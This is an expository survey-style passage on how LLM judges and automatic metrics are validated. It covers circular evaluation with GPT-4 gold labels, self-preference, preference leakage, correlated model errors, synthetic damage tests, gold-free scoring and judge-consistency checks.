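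Another result in the same paper suggests that GPT-4 may be lenient when judging TIGERScore, which was trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 checked 20 of TIGERScore's error analyses for each task and found 89% free of hallucinations and factual errors. Human experts who looked for hallucinations and faulty logic accepted only 64% of the individual explanations. An analysis can contain several explanations, so under equal standards the share of faultless analyses should usually be lower than the share of faultless explanations. However, the samples and instructions differed, and GPT-4 may be just as lenient when judging other metrics.

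Some results also give good reason to doubt that circularity had a large effect. GPT-4's own scores match its comparisons only weakly, and GPT-3.5, from the same company, came tenth. TIGERScore's result on long answers isn't unusually good either, since its 13B model beat the best metric outside the GPT family by 3.9 points, compared with 4.1 on story generation and 5.7 on instruction following, where the gold scores came from people.

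The weak match between GPT-4's scores and its comparisons does not show that shared bias contributes little to that match. In the example with metrics A and B, adding noise to B would lower its correlation with the gold score, but the shared bias would still account for a third of their covariance. Shared errors can therefore make up as large a proportion of a low correlation as of a high one.

The comparison with the other tasks is better evidence. It suggests that any advantage was modest, but so is TIGERScore's lead over UniEval. That lead shows that TIGERScore predicts GPT-4's preferences better than UniEval does, but it is weak evidence about human preferences.

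### JudgeLM and its teacher

The same circularity is stronger in *JudgeLM*, where Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained open models to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts. They collected answers from 11 language models, had GPT-4 score them in pairs, and trained judges of three sizes on 100,000 scored pairs. They then tested the judges on 5,000 more pairs labelled by GPT-4 and on PandaLM, an existing set of pairs with human labels.

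| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4's labels | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 63.0% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 81.1% | 65.1% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | Source of the labels | 66.5% |

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report that the student agrees with its teacher, GPT-4, more than 90% of the time. They say this surpasses agreement between humans, for which they cite a maximum of 82% on MT-Bench. The two figures measure different things, since a student that copied all of GPT-4's judgements, including its mistakes, would reach 100% agreement with the teacher.

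The gap between JudgeLM and GPT-3.5 is a better guide to circularity than the largest model's drop from 89% to 75%, because the two test sets contain different questions and GPT-3.5 also did worse on PandaLM. For the smallest JudgeLM, the gap shrinks from 7.3 points on GPT-4's labels to 2.1 on human labels, and for the largest, from 15.2 to 12.2. Part of that shrinkage may instead come from JudgeLM having trained on questions like those in its own test set. The largest model keeps most of its advantage on human labels, so it had learned much more than GPT-4's quirks.

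When scored against human labels, the largest JudgeLM beat its teacher, GPT-4, by almost 9 points. A test that treats GPT-4's labels as correct cannot show this, because it counts every disagreement with GPT-4 as an error. Using a model's labels as gold therefore overrates metrics that copy the model and underrates those that improve on it.

Zhu and colleagues checked and re-annotated the test labels themselves, which makes the labels less dependent on GPT-4 to the extent that they changed them. But in experiments cited by Dietz and colleagues, people who saw a model's verdict before giving their own tended to go along with it, even when it was wrong. Labelling the pairs without seeing GPT-4's verdicts would have been a stronger safeguard.

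### Models that prefer their own text

When the gold model also wrote some of the texts under test, it may rank them too highly. Suppose people would rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, but the gold model wrote B and puts it first. A metric that ranks the answers as people do then disagrees with the gold model on one of six pairs and has a tau of 0.67. A metric that shares the gold model's preference for B has a tau of 1.

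Dietz and colleagues explain self-preference by noting that a language model assigns a high probability to text resembling its own output. The model may then rate that text higher because of this familiarity. Preferring its own answers isn't always a bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. Researchers can detect the bias only by comparing the model's preferences with trusted ones, such as those of human raters.

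Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour text from a different model that learned from its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each teacher's answers, so that students of the same type differed only in their teacher. The students then answered 1,305 questions from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, and the teachers judged their answers in pairs.

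The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let W(s, j) be the share of comparisons that student s wins under judge j. Teachers 1 and 2 taught students 1 and 2. For student 1, the relative advantage is

[W(1, 1) − average] / average

where the average is that of W(1, 1) and W(1, 2). The leakage score is the mean of the two students' advantages. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other one, the score is 20%.

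| Pair of teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For the pairs that include Gemini, the bias is large enough to determine which of two similar student models wins. Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

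| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4-turbo judging for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-3.5-turbo judging for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

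The preference was almost as strong when it passed through an intermediate model, so leakage can occur even when a researcher finds no direct link between a judge and a system. The score in the last row may be low because older models had different preferences, as Li and colleagues suggest, or because they were such weak judges that their verdicts were closer to random, which would push the leakage score towards 0.

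Leakage also depends on how the student learns. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when teachers chose between pairs of responses instead of writing the training answers, and it disappeared when students saw a few of a teacher's answers as examples in the prompt. Leakage rose with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, with no safe threshold. The smallest students showed the most leakage, perhaps because they picked up the teacher's formatting more easily than its knowledge.

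Judges identified their own students' answers about as well as guessing would, so their bias did not seem to come from recognising them. Yet the answers carried traces of their origin, since a small classifier, BERT, identified which of the three teachers had trained a student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Style and formatting therefore explain much of the bias in that pair, but for Llama and Gemini neither change cut the score by more than a quarter.

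The effect on public rankings seems smaller. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2.0, which a GPT-4 model judges, with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Three sizes of Vicuna, a model related to GPT-4, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. Three models are too few to separate leakage from other differences between the two leaderboards.

All these students learned to write answers, while TIGERScore and JudgeLM learned to score them, so the leakage scores do not show how much bias a metric inherits from its teacher. But they are a reason to check the texts under test too. If one of the systems in a long-form test learned from GPT-4, GPT-4's win counts may overrate that system, and a metric unconnected to GPT-4 will then lose points for ranking the system correctly.

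### Tests that found no bias

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges have similar preferences. The leakage score only measures how differently two judges treat the same students, so a preference that both judges share cancels out. The high scores for both pairs that include Gemini fit the second explanation, since Gemini's preferences would then differ from those of the other two judges.

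*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* reports another null result, on a very different task. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) had models read academic papers and draw graphs of which factors cause which. DeepSeek v3.2 scored the graphs from 0 to 1. One of the tested models, DeepSeek R1, came from the same company, so the team checked whether the judge favoured it by comparing the judge's scores with those Gemini 3 Flash gave the same graphs.

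| Graphs drawn by | Number of graphs | Average gap between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 292 | 0.128 |
| QwQ 32B | 89 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 214 | 0.114 |

(The paper is inconsistent about which judge gave the higher scores, but the gaps are what matter here.)

If DeepSeek v3.2 scored R1 differently because the two models are related, the gap between the two judges should be clearly different for R1 than for Llama. The gaps differ by only 0.014, with a standard error of about 0.008 based on the usual spread of differences between the judges. A family effect of more than about 0.03 is therefore unlikely, so this null result is informative and doesn't just reflect a small sample.

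The task probably helped, because the judge followed a detailed rubric to compare each graph with the source text and a human-drawn graph, which left little room for its own preferences. Li and colleagues likewise found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. But Saklad and colleagues compared one model judge with another rather than with people, so their test also misses any preference the two judges share.

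### Mistakes that most models share

Shared mistakes are common even between models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Overall agreement would be a poorer measure of shared mistakes, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

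| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues then estimated what leads two models to make the same mistakes. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points, and accuracy mattered far more. Their estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Researchers want strong models as judges, so switching to another company's best model may remove few of the shared mistakes. On the Hugging Face data, company and design mattered more, adding about 7 and 8 points respectively.

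Models with different names can also be very similar. On Helm, when a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer and the study will count it as a shared mistake. Wrong keys account for a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, so they could help explain why more accurate models agree more often. They are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because less accurate models also agree far more often than chance.

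The study also shows what happens when a judge model's answers serve as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weak model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them, so the judge marks 55 + 9 = 64 of the weak model's answers correct, which is 4 too many. A strong model gets 90 right, including 78 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 8 questions and give the same wrong answer on about 5, so the judge marks 83 of the strong model's answers correct, which is 7 too few. The measured gap between the two models is 19 points, while the true gap is 30.

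Kim and colleagues found in real data that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A metric tested against gold scores from such a judge gains credit for repeating the judge's mistakes and loses credit for recognising answers that the judge got wrong.

### The debate in information retrieval

A test of a search system is circular when the system contains the tool that later grades it. Dietz and colleagues list this circularity first among 14 recurring problems, or "tropes", in using language models for evaluation. They quote Ian Soboroff's argument that a model that produces the gold judgements also sets an upper limit on measured performance, as GPT-4 would have done for JudgeLM.

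They demonstrated the effect with UMBRELA, the tool whose relevance judgements had agreed so well with human ones at TREC. They took the 60 best systems from the 2024 campaign and reordered each system's results by UMBRELA's grades. This improved the systems by human judgement, but UMBRELA's scores overstated the gain. Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human judgements.

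The reordering also lowered Kendall's tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings of the systems from 0.84 to 0.63, and raised the share of pairs on which the two rankings disagreed from 8% to 18%. Among the top 20 reordered systems, tau was only 0.44.

Shared errors probably do not explain the whole fall. Reordering every system by the same grades makes the systems more alike and so harder to rank. In Clarke and Dietz's analysis, tau among the top 20 original systems was already as low as 0.51, so circularity may have added little to the disagreement there. The inflated scores are clearer evidence of circularity, but they come from an extreme case in which the system and the gold used identical grades, while most metrics share only part of the gold model's bias.

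Dietz and colleagues accept that model judgements are fast and cheap and that a search system may benefit from including them. But they object to using the same tool, or a closely related one, both as part of a system and to grade it.

### Whether unrelated judges solve the problem

Simply asking a judge to be fair does not work, at least on Li and colleagues' evidence. They had GPT-4 judge human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student model of GPT-4. Their measure of bias was the share of pairs in which GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer minus the share in which it wrongly rejected that answer, and the result was 17.8 percentage points.

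| Remedy | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Different prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Correcting verdicts with a held-out set | 7.3 |

It is surprising that paraphrasing failed, since removing style had halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini in the other experiment. Rewriting text can bring two judges' scores closer together without bringing either judge's scores closer to human ones. The correction that did work needs held-out examples to estimate the bias.

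The more common remedy is to take the gold scores from another model family. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. Their alternative is a majority vote among judges from several families, excluding any judge related to the system being scored. They did not test either approach.

The example with metrics A and B shows when panels should work. The table gives each metric's correlation with the gold score. A is the better metric, and B shares the bias of one judge. Each judge's bias has a variance of 0.5, and a panel's score is the average of its members' scores. In the middle columns, the judges' biases are unrelated. In the last two, half of the variance of each bias comes from a component common to all models.

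| Source of the gold | A, separate biases | B, separate biases | A, half shared | B, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The related judge | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| One unrelated judge | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| The related judge and two others | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| The two others only | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Very many unrelated judges | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

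If each family has its own bias, a single unrelated judge is enough to put A correctly ahead of B. A panel of three that includes the related judge also puts A ahead, but by only 0.03. Leaving that judge out widens the lead to 0.12. If half of the bias is common to all models, B stays ahead in every row. With these numbers, unrelated judges give the right order only if less than about 45% of the bias is common. Adding more unrelated judges doesn't change that threshold, because averaging removes only the biases that differ.

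Nobody has measured that share for long-form answers. The leakage scores fell sharply as the judge became less closely related to the teacher, which is encouraging for biases specific to one model family. But the multiple-choice results show that strong models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

There is some direct evidence that using a different model family can help. Li, Walden and colleagues tested DoGMaTiQ, their tool for writing questions about long reports, against a probe designed to exploit circular evaluation. The tool withstood the probe when they based the questions on source documents and used a different model family (the two families were Claude and Llama). Because they did both at once, the result doesn't show how much the change of family contributed.

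Valence, a company that sells AI coaching, used the same approach. Dietz and colleagues report that its evaluation model had rated the coaching more highly than people did. The company now uses separate models to write the coaching and to score it, and calibrates the scores against human labels. Kim and colleagues recommend such calibration for every combination of judge and model. This takes more work than a single overall correction, but it accounts for a judge overrating some models and underrating others.

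An unrelated judge can expose circularity even when it can't restore the right order. In the table, replacing the related judge with one unrelated judge leaves A at 0.58 but lowers B from 0.71 to 0.47 or 0.59. A researcher can therefore collect gold scores twice, using judges from two families, and look for metrics whose correlation falls when the scores no longer come from a judge in their own family. If the correlation fell for every metric, that would point to a noisier judge instead.

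For TIGERScore, this would take another 2,400 comparisons from a model outside the GPT family. If TIGERScore's lead over UniEval disappeared while the other metrics kept their order, GPT-4's biases would probably explain it. If the lead remained, TIGERScore might be the better metric, or both judges might share mistakes that favour it.

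## Orderings built by damaging text, and tests that use no labels

Researchers can also create an order of quality by damaging a good reference answer to several known degrees. They then check whether a metric's score falls as the damage grows. Because they know how each text was made, nobody has to decide which is better. Other tests use no gold scores and check only whether a judge contradicts itself or agrees with other judgements.

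### Six levels of damage

Eigler and colleagues tested the first idea in March 2026 across three tasks and several languages. Their method, Meta-Judge, prompts a language model to rewrite a reference answer at one of six damage levels. The table summarises their instructions for question answering, with an invented example based on the reference answer "The Mahen Theatre opened in Brno on 14 November 1882".

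| Level | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase and keep the exact meaning | Audiences first entered Brno's Mahen Theatre on 14 November 1882. |
| 1 | Stay true, but simplify or generalise | The Mahen Theatre opened in Brno in 1882. |
| 2 | Leave out a specific detail | The Mahen Theatre opened in Brno. |
| 3 | Change one detail to a plausible wrong one | The Mahen Theatre opened in Olomouc on 14 November 1882. |
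| 4 | Change the main subject or object | The railway station opened in Brno on 14 November 1882. |
| 5 | Answer fluently but completely wrongly | It opened in Prague in the spring of 1921. |

The damage level takes the place of the human rating. Let sᵢ be the scores that metric i gives to the damaged texts, and let l be their damage levels. A higher level means a worse text, so the levels get a minus sign:

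r_syn(i) = ρ(sᵢ, −l)

where ρ is Spearman's correlation. On a dataset of real system outputs with human ratings h, the same metric has the usual correlation r_hum(i) = ρ(sᵢ, h), now using its scores for those outputs. Repeating this for every metric gives two lists of correlations, and the meta-correlation compares them:

MC = ρ(r_hum, r_syn)

A meta-correlation of 1 means that damaged text ranks the metrics exactly as human ratings do.

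The team damaged the texts with three open models (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 30B), each prompted with and without examples of the damage levels, for six runs per dataset. They tested seven metrics: BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, BERTScore, COMET, BLEURT (another trained metric) and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. Each metric had four settings, so every meta-correlation compares 28 pairs of numbers. These pairs are less informative than pairs from 28 separate metrics would be, because the four settings of a metric often give similar results.

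### Agreement with human ratings

The table gives the lowest and highest meta-correlation for each dataset. CUS-QA contains questions about local knowledge in three countries, and MOCHA tests reading comprehension.

| Task | Dataset | Meta-correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | CUS-QA, Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Question answering | CUS-QA, Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Question answering | CUS-QA, Ukrainian | 0.61 to 0.82 |
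| Question answering | CUS-QA, translated into English | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Question answering | MOCHA | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Summarisation | RoSE | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| Translation | WMT 2024, Czech–Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation | WMT 2024, English–Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation | WMT 2024, English–Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |
| Translation | WMT 2021, English–Hausa and Xhosa–Zulu (Llama models only) | 0.30 to 0.54 |

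Qwen did notably worse than the Llama models on the two 2021 language pairs. Its meta-correlation on them, in the version based on Kendall's tau, was between −0.06 and 0.11.

The high figures for Czech–Ukrainian are partly an artefact. The standard ROUGE software discards most Cyrillic letters, so all four ROUGE settings fail on Ukrainian and come last in both rankings. This makes the two rankings look more alike, just as including very weak systems does when researchers rank systems. Without the ROUGE settings, the correlations that Eigler and colleagues publish for each metric still give a meta-correlation of 0.67 to 0.91, well above the figures for the other language pairs.

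The low figures for English–Czech are also partly misleading. On the human ratings, 22 of the 28 settings have correlations between 0.20 and 0.26, so their order is close to arbitrary and no stand-in could be expected to reproduce it. The best four settings, three COMET models and one BLEURT model, have clearly higher correlations than the rest. The damaged texts identified the same four in four of the six runs, including one with a meta-correlation of only 0.28, so a researcher could have used any of those four runs to choose a good metric for English–Czech.

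Damaged text is a poor guide to a metric's absolute performance. On the Czech questions, BLEU based on four-word sequences correlated at 0.34 with human ratings but between −0.30 and 0.03 with the damage levels. The paraphrases are probably responsible. In the example above, the faithful paraphrase shares only one four-word sequence with the reference, while the answer about the railway station shares four. A word-overlap metric therefore scores the seriously damaged answer at level 4 above the undamaged one at level 0. Real systems presumably don't combine good content with unusual wording so reliably, which would explain why BLEU does better on their answers.

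### Invented errors and real errors

A model told to make mistakes may not make the same ones as real systems, as the summarisation results illustrate. The human scores in RoSE depend on how many of the reference summary's facts a summary contains. METEOR can give more weight to recall (how much of the reference the output covers) or to precision (how much of the output appears in the reference). With its remaining setting held fixed, the recall-heavy version had a correlation of 0.71 with the human scores, and the precision-heavy version had 0.40. On the texts that Llama 3.3 damaged after seeing examples, both versions had a correlation of 0.30.

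Real summaries differ greatly in which facts they include, so a metric needs to measure coverage. The damaged summaries apparently tested something other than coverage, and the run that used them has the lowest meta-correlation in the table, 0.04.

Artificial damage may also favour metrics trained on it. BLEURT's developers trained it partly on randomly corrupted sentences, for example ones with words dropped. With both Llama models, the largest of the older BLEURT models came first of 28 on the damaged summaries but 15th on the human scores. But it did poorly on the damaged Czech answers, so this advantage is not general.

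The method also always ranks an answer that omits a fact (level 2) above one that gets a fact wrong (level 3), which is a value judgement. This is reasonable for a date in a quiz answer, but a patient may be worse off with an answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction than with one that gets the drug's year of approval wrong. Each label records the damage that the prompt requested, so it is wrong if the model changes nothing at level 3 or changes the meaning at level 0.

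Eigler and colleagues checked whether the wording of the damage instructions matters. Five versions of the prompt gave very similar results on the Czech questions, with a standard deviation below 0.06 for each model, but this is one of the datasets where the method works best. The choice of model mattered much more on MOCHA, where, without examples in the prompt, Qwen reached 0.87 and Llama 4 only 0.21. A researcher with a new task can't tell in advance which model to use, because computing a meta-correlation requires the human ratings that the method is supposed to replace. The team accepts that new tasks may still need a small pilot sample of human ratings.

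They argue that circularity is a critical problem mainly when the same model damages the texts and serves as the judge under test. None of their seven metrics is a prompted language model, so their experiment had no such overlap. Their position is reasonable for BLEU or COMET, but many researchers now want to test judge models. If a model from the same family generated the errors, they will be errors that model rates as plausible, and a judge without a reference answer may rate them as plausible too. Researchers can check for this as they would with win counts, by repeating the test with a model from a different family.

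### Damage by fixed rules

A researcher can damage texts with a fixed rule instead of relying on a model to follow instructions. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), using peer reviews of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. For example, they deleted every other sentence of a review, which certainly removes information.

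They also made changes that should not affect the score, such as adding the same meaningless sentences to every review. Such changes are useful in a damage test because a metric that lowers its score after any edit would pass a test that included only harmful edits.

For each change, they report how far the average score moved in units of the scores' standard deviation:

d = (average after − average before) / √[(σ² before + σ² after) / 2]

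The table shows some of the results. LMExaminer is GPT-4o prompted to score a review, and GEM-S is the team's own metric.

| Change to the review | Score should | BERTScore | LMExaminer | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | Fall | −0.10 | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Delete, then let GPT-4o fill the gaps | Fall | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| Replace with a review based only on the abstract | Fall | +0.84 | +0.72 | −0.57 |
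| Let GPT-4o rephrase it | Stay the same | +0.13 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Add meaningless sentences | Stay the same | +0.06 | +0.11 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o was more sensitive to missing sentences than any other metric, but it gave much higher scores to reviews by a model that had read only the abstract. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote these reviews and people wrote the originals, so the writer changed along with the information available, and the higher scores may reflect smoother prose. Padding had a statistically significant but small effect on GPT-4o's scores, about a tenth of a standard deviation. This bias matters if someone deliberately pads their text to win a benchmark, but much less in ordinary use.

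Fixed rules guarantee that the text is damaged, but the damage is crude. Few real reviews are missing every second sentence, so a metric that passes this test may still fail to detect a subtle misreading of the paper.

### Information shared with other judgements

GEM-S belongs to a family of metrics that use other people's answers without treating any of them as correct. The idea comes from economists and computer scientists who study how to reward honest opinions that nobody can verify. If two reviewers read the same paper independently, whatever they both mention probably comes from the paper. A review is therefore informative if it makes other reviews of the same paper easier to predict.

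GEM, the basic version, measures this with a language model. Let x be the review under test and y another review of the same paper. The score is

GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

where P(y) is the probability the model assigns to y, and P(y | x) is the probability it assigns after reading x. If x makes y eight times as probable, the score is ln 8 ≈ 2.1. If x is useless, the score is about 0. The average over many papers estimates the mutual information between the two sets of reviews, which is the standard measure of how much one tells us about the other.

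Two reviews can resemble each other for trivial reasons, such as a similar style or topic. The team therefore has GPT-4o summarise both reviews in a uniform style first. GEM-S goes further and gives the model the paper's abstract z in both terms, so that a review earns nothing for repeating it:

GEM-S(x, y) = log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | z)

Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of score works under strong assumptions. Suppose reviewer L's reviews are equivalent to reviewer H's with noise added. If the language model's probabilities are accurate to within ε, H's score can fall below L's by at most ε with unlimited data. The proof also requires that reviewers have nothing in common except the paper. It does not cover two reviewers who each notice something the other missed, because neither set of reviews is a noisier version of the other.

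The team checked the metric against an instructor's grades of A, B or C for about 180 reviews that graduate students had written of each other's project proposals. GPT-4o's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.54 with the grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S, 0.43 for GEM and 0.02 for BLEU. With so few reviews and only one grader, the difference between GPT-4o and GEM-S could easily be due to chance.

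The choice of what to discount can change the result. When the team scored model-written reviews of the ICLR papers, several large models beat the human reviewers under both GEM and GEM-S. The human reviewers came first once the team also discounted the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. The models had apparently gained much of their score by repeating those statements.

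GEM rewards agreement with other answers, so those answers need to contain independent human information. The team warns that if every reviewer submitted text from GPT-4o, GPT-4o would unfairly get the highest score. GEM may suit long-form forum questions, which often have several human answers. It is unsuitable for MixInstruct because models wrote most of the reference answers.

### What judges' scores can reveal without gold

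Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test for a disease that no existing test detects perfectly. Statisticians have studied what they can learn from such imperfect tests. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) extend this work to judge models in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. They ask when unlimited data from a judge would be enough to determine the true ranking of the systems it scores.

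The answer depends on how many score levels there are. Suppose a judge marks each answer as good or bad. It passes a share a of the answers that are truly good and a share b of those that are truly bad. A system with a share p of good answers then has an observed pass rate of

pass rate = pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p

If a judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, and both rates are the same for every system, then a system with a larger share of good answers always has a higher pass rate. The ranking is then correct even if the judge is poor. For example, if the judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a system with 60% good answers has a pass rate of 60%, and one with 40% good answers has a pass rate of 50%. However, a researcher cannot work out how accurate the judge is from the pass rates alone.

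With three levels, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge gives these scores to two systems:

| System | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.00 |
| B | 45% | 35% | 20% | 1.75 |

If the judge is always right, A is better. But the judge might be too strict and give a 1 to half of the answers that deserve a 2. In that case, 70% of B's answers deserve a 2, although only 35% received one. B's true shares are then 10%, 70% and 20%, and its true average is 2.10, so B is better. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more scores from the same judge would not show which is right. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't remove the problem in general either.

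The two-level result depends on the judge treating all systems the same way. Suppose one system's style leads the judge in the first example to pass 50% of its bad answers instead of 30%. If 45% of that system's answers are good, its pass rate is 63.5%, and it ranks above the system with 60% good answers. Self-preference and preference leakage have this effect. The team's theory allows for a judge that favours itself, if there are at least two judges and four systems, but not for one that favours arbitrary systems.

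Researchers can test how much their ranking depends on assumptions about how a judge treats different systems. One statistical model allows them to gradually increase the differences in treatment and re-estimate the ranking. On three of five benchmarks, the ranking barely changed, with a correlation above 0.95 between the first estimate and later ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 on the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

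The model also gives more reliable margins of error than the usual method, bootstrapping, which resamples the questions and treats the judge as accurate. The table shows how often each method's 95% interval contained a system's true rank.

| Benchmark | Bootstrapping | Model with uncertain judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 37% | 74% |
| SummEval | 73% | 92% |
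| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

The model does better because its intervals are wider, though they are still too narrow on Omni-MATH. The judges in the three tests on new outputs were two small models from 2024, which the team chose because they were imperfect.

### Checking whether a judge contradicts itself

A simpler test checks a judge's verdicts for contradictions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE, a test set built for this purpose, with 650 questions and six answers to each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts per question. A full run cost less than $7.

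SAGE reports two numbers:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- Total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that someone would have to change to make them fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

The table shows some of the results for 13 judges from 2025 or earlier.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Violations, easy | Instability, hard | Violations, hard |
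|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 1.1 | 25.0% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.2 | 43.6% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 3.4 | 57.3% | 8.9 |

The number of violations adds little information beyond the instability. Every pair with conflicting verdicts forces at least one change, so the number of violations is at least 15 times the instability. These forced changes account for at least 89% of the violations for all 13 judges. SAGE therefore mostly measures sensitivity to the order of the answers, and cycles contribute little.

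Feng and colleagues argue, partly with a proof, that these numbers also indicate a judge's accuracy. If the answers have a true ranking, a judge with no errors has no contradictions, so a judge must make at least as many errors as it has violations. GPT-5-Chat's 6.7 violations on the hard version therefore mean that at least 22% of its verdicts were wrong.

This is only a lower limit. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, whichever answer comes first, and has no violations. The same is true of a judge that ranks every set of answers in the reverse of the correct order. Inconsistency can therefore rule a judge out, but a perfectly consistent judge can have any level of accuracy.

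The rest of the argument is that, across the 13 judges, instability correlated with error rates on the adversarial part of LLMBar (Spearman's correlation 0.80) and on RewardBench 2 (0.89). These correlations are strong, but with 13 judges the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.95. The judges also range from a small open model to the best model of mid-2025, and more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The correlations therefore do not show that consistency can separate two judges of similar ability, which is the choice researchers usually face. And 599 of SAGE's 650 questions come from RewardBench 2, so the second correlation measures instability and error on largely the same questions.

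The team found that instability fell by 16% when judges first wrote down criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair. The team concludes that judges otherwise change their standards from pair to pair. Fixed criteria are a sensible remedy, but the experiment measured only consistency, and a judge with bad criteria would be consistently wrong.

They also gave the test to 20 graduate students, whose instability was 14.5% on the easy version and 33.2% on the hard one. Gemini's was lower on both. The team takes this as evidence that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard, but the comparison is unfair to people. Different students judged the two orders of each pair, so their instability includes disagreement between people, while each model was compared only with itself.

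### Consistent judges that disagree with people

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that the gap between consistency and accuracy can be large. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each scored 300 answers three times from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
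| Pearson's correlation with human ratings | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

Noisy human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. The more consistent model was less accurate, but two models are too few to show a pattern.

Agreement between the judges was no better a sign of accuracy. Their scores correlated at 0.53 with each other, but only at 0.28 and 0.34 with the human ratings. If the human ratings were all their scores had in common, the correlation between the judges would be about 0.09 (0.28 × 0.34). Most of their agreement must therefore come from something that people did not reward. A researcher who saw only the judges' scores could easily have mistaken this shared error for evidence of quality.

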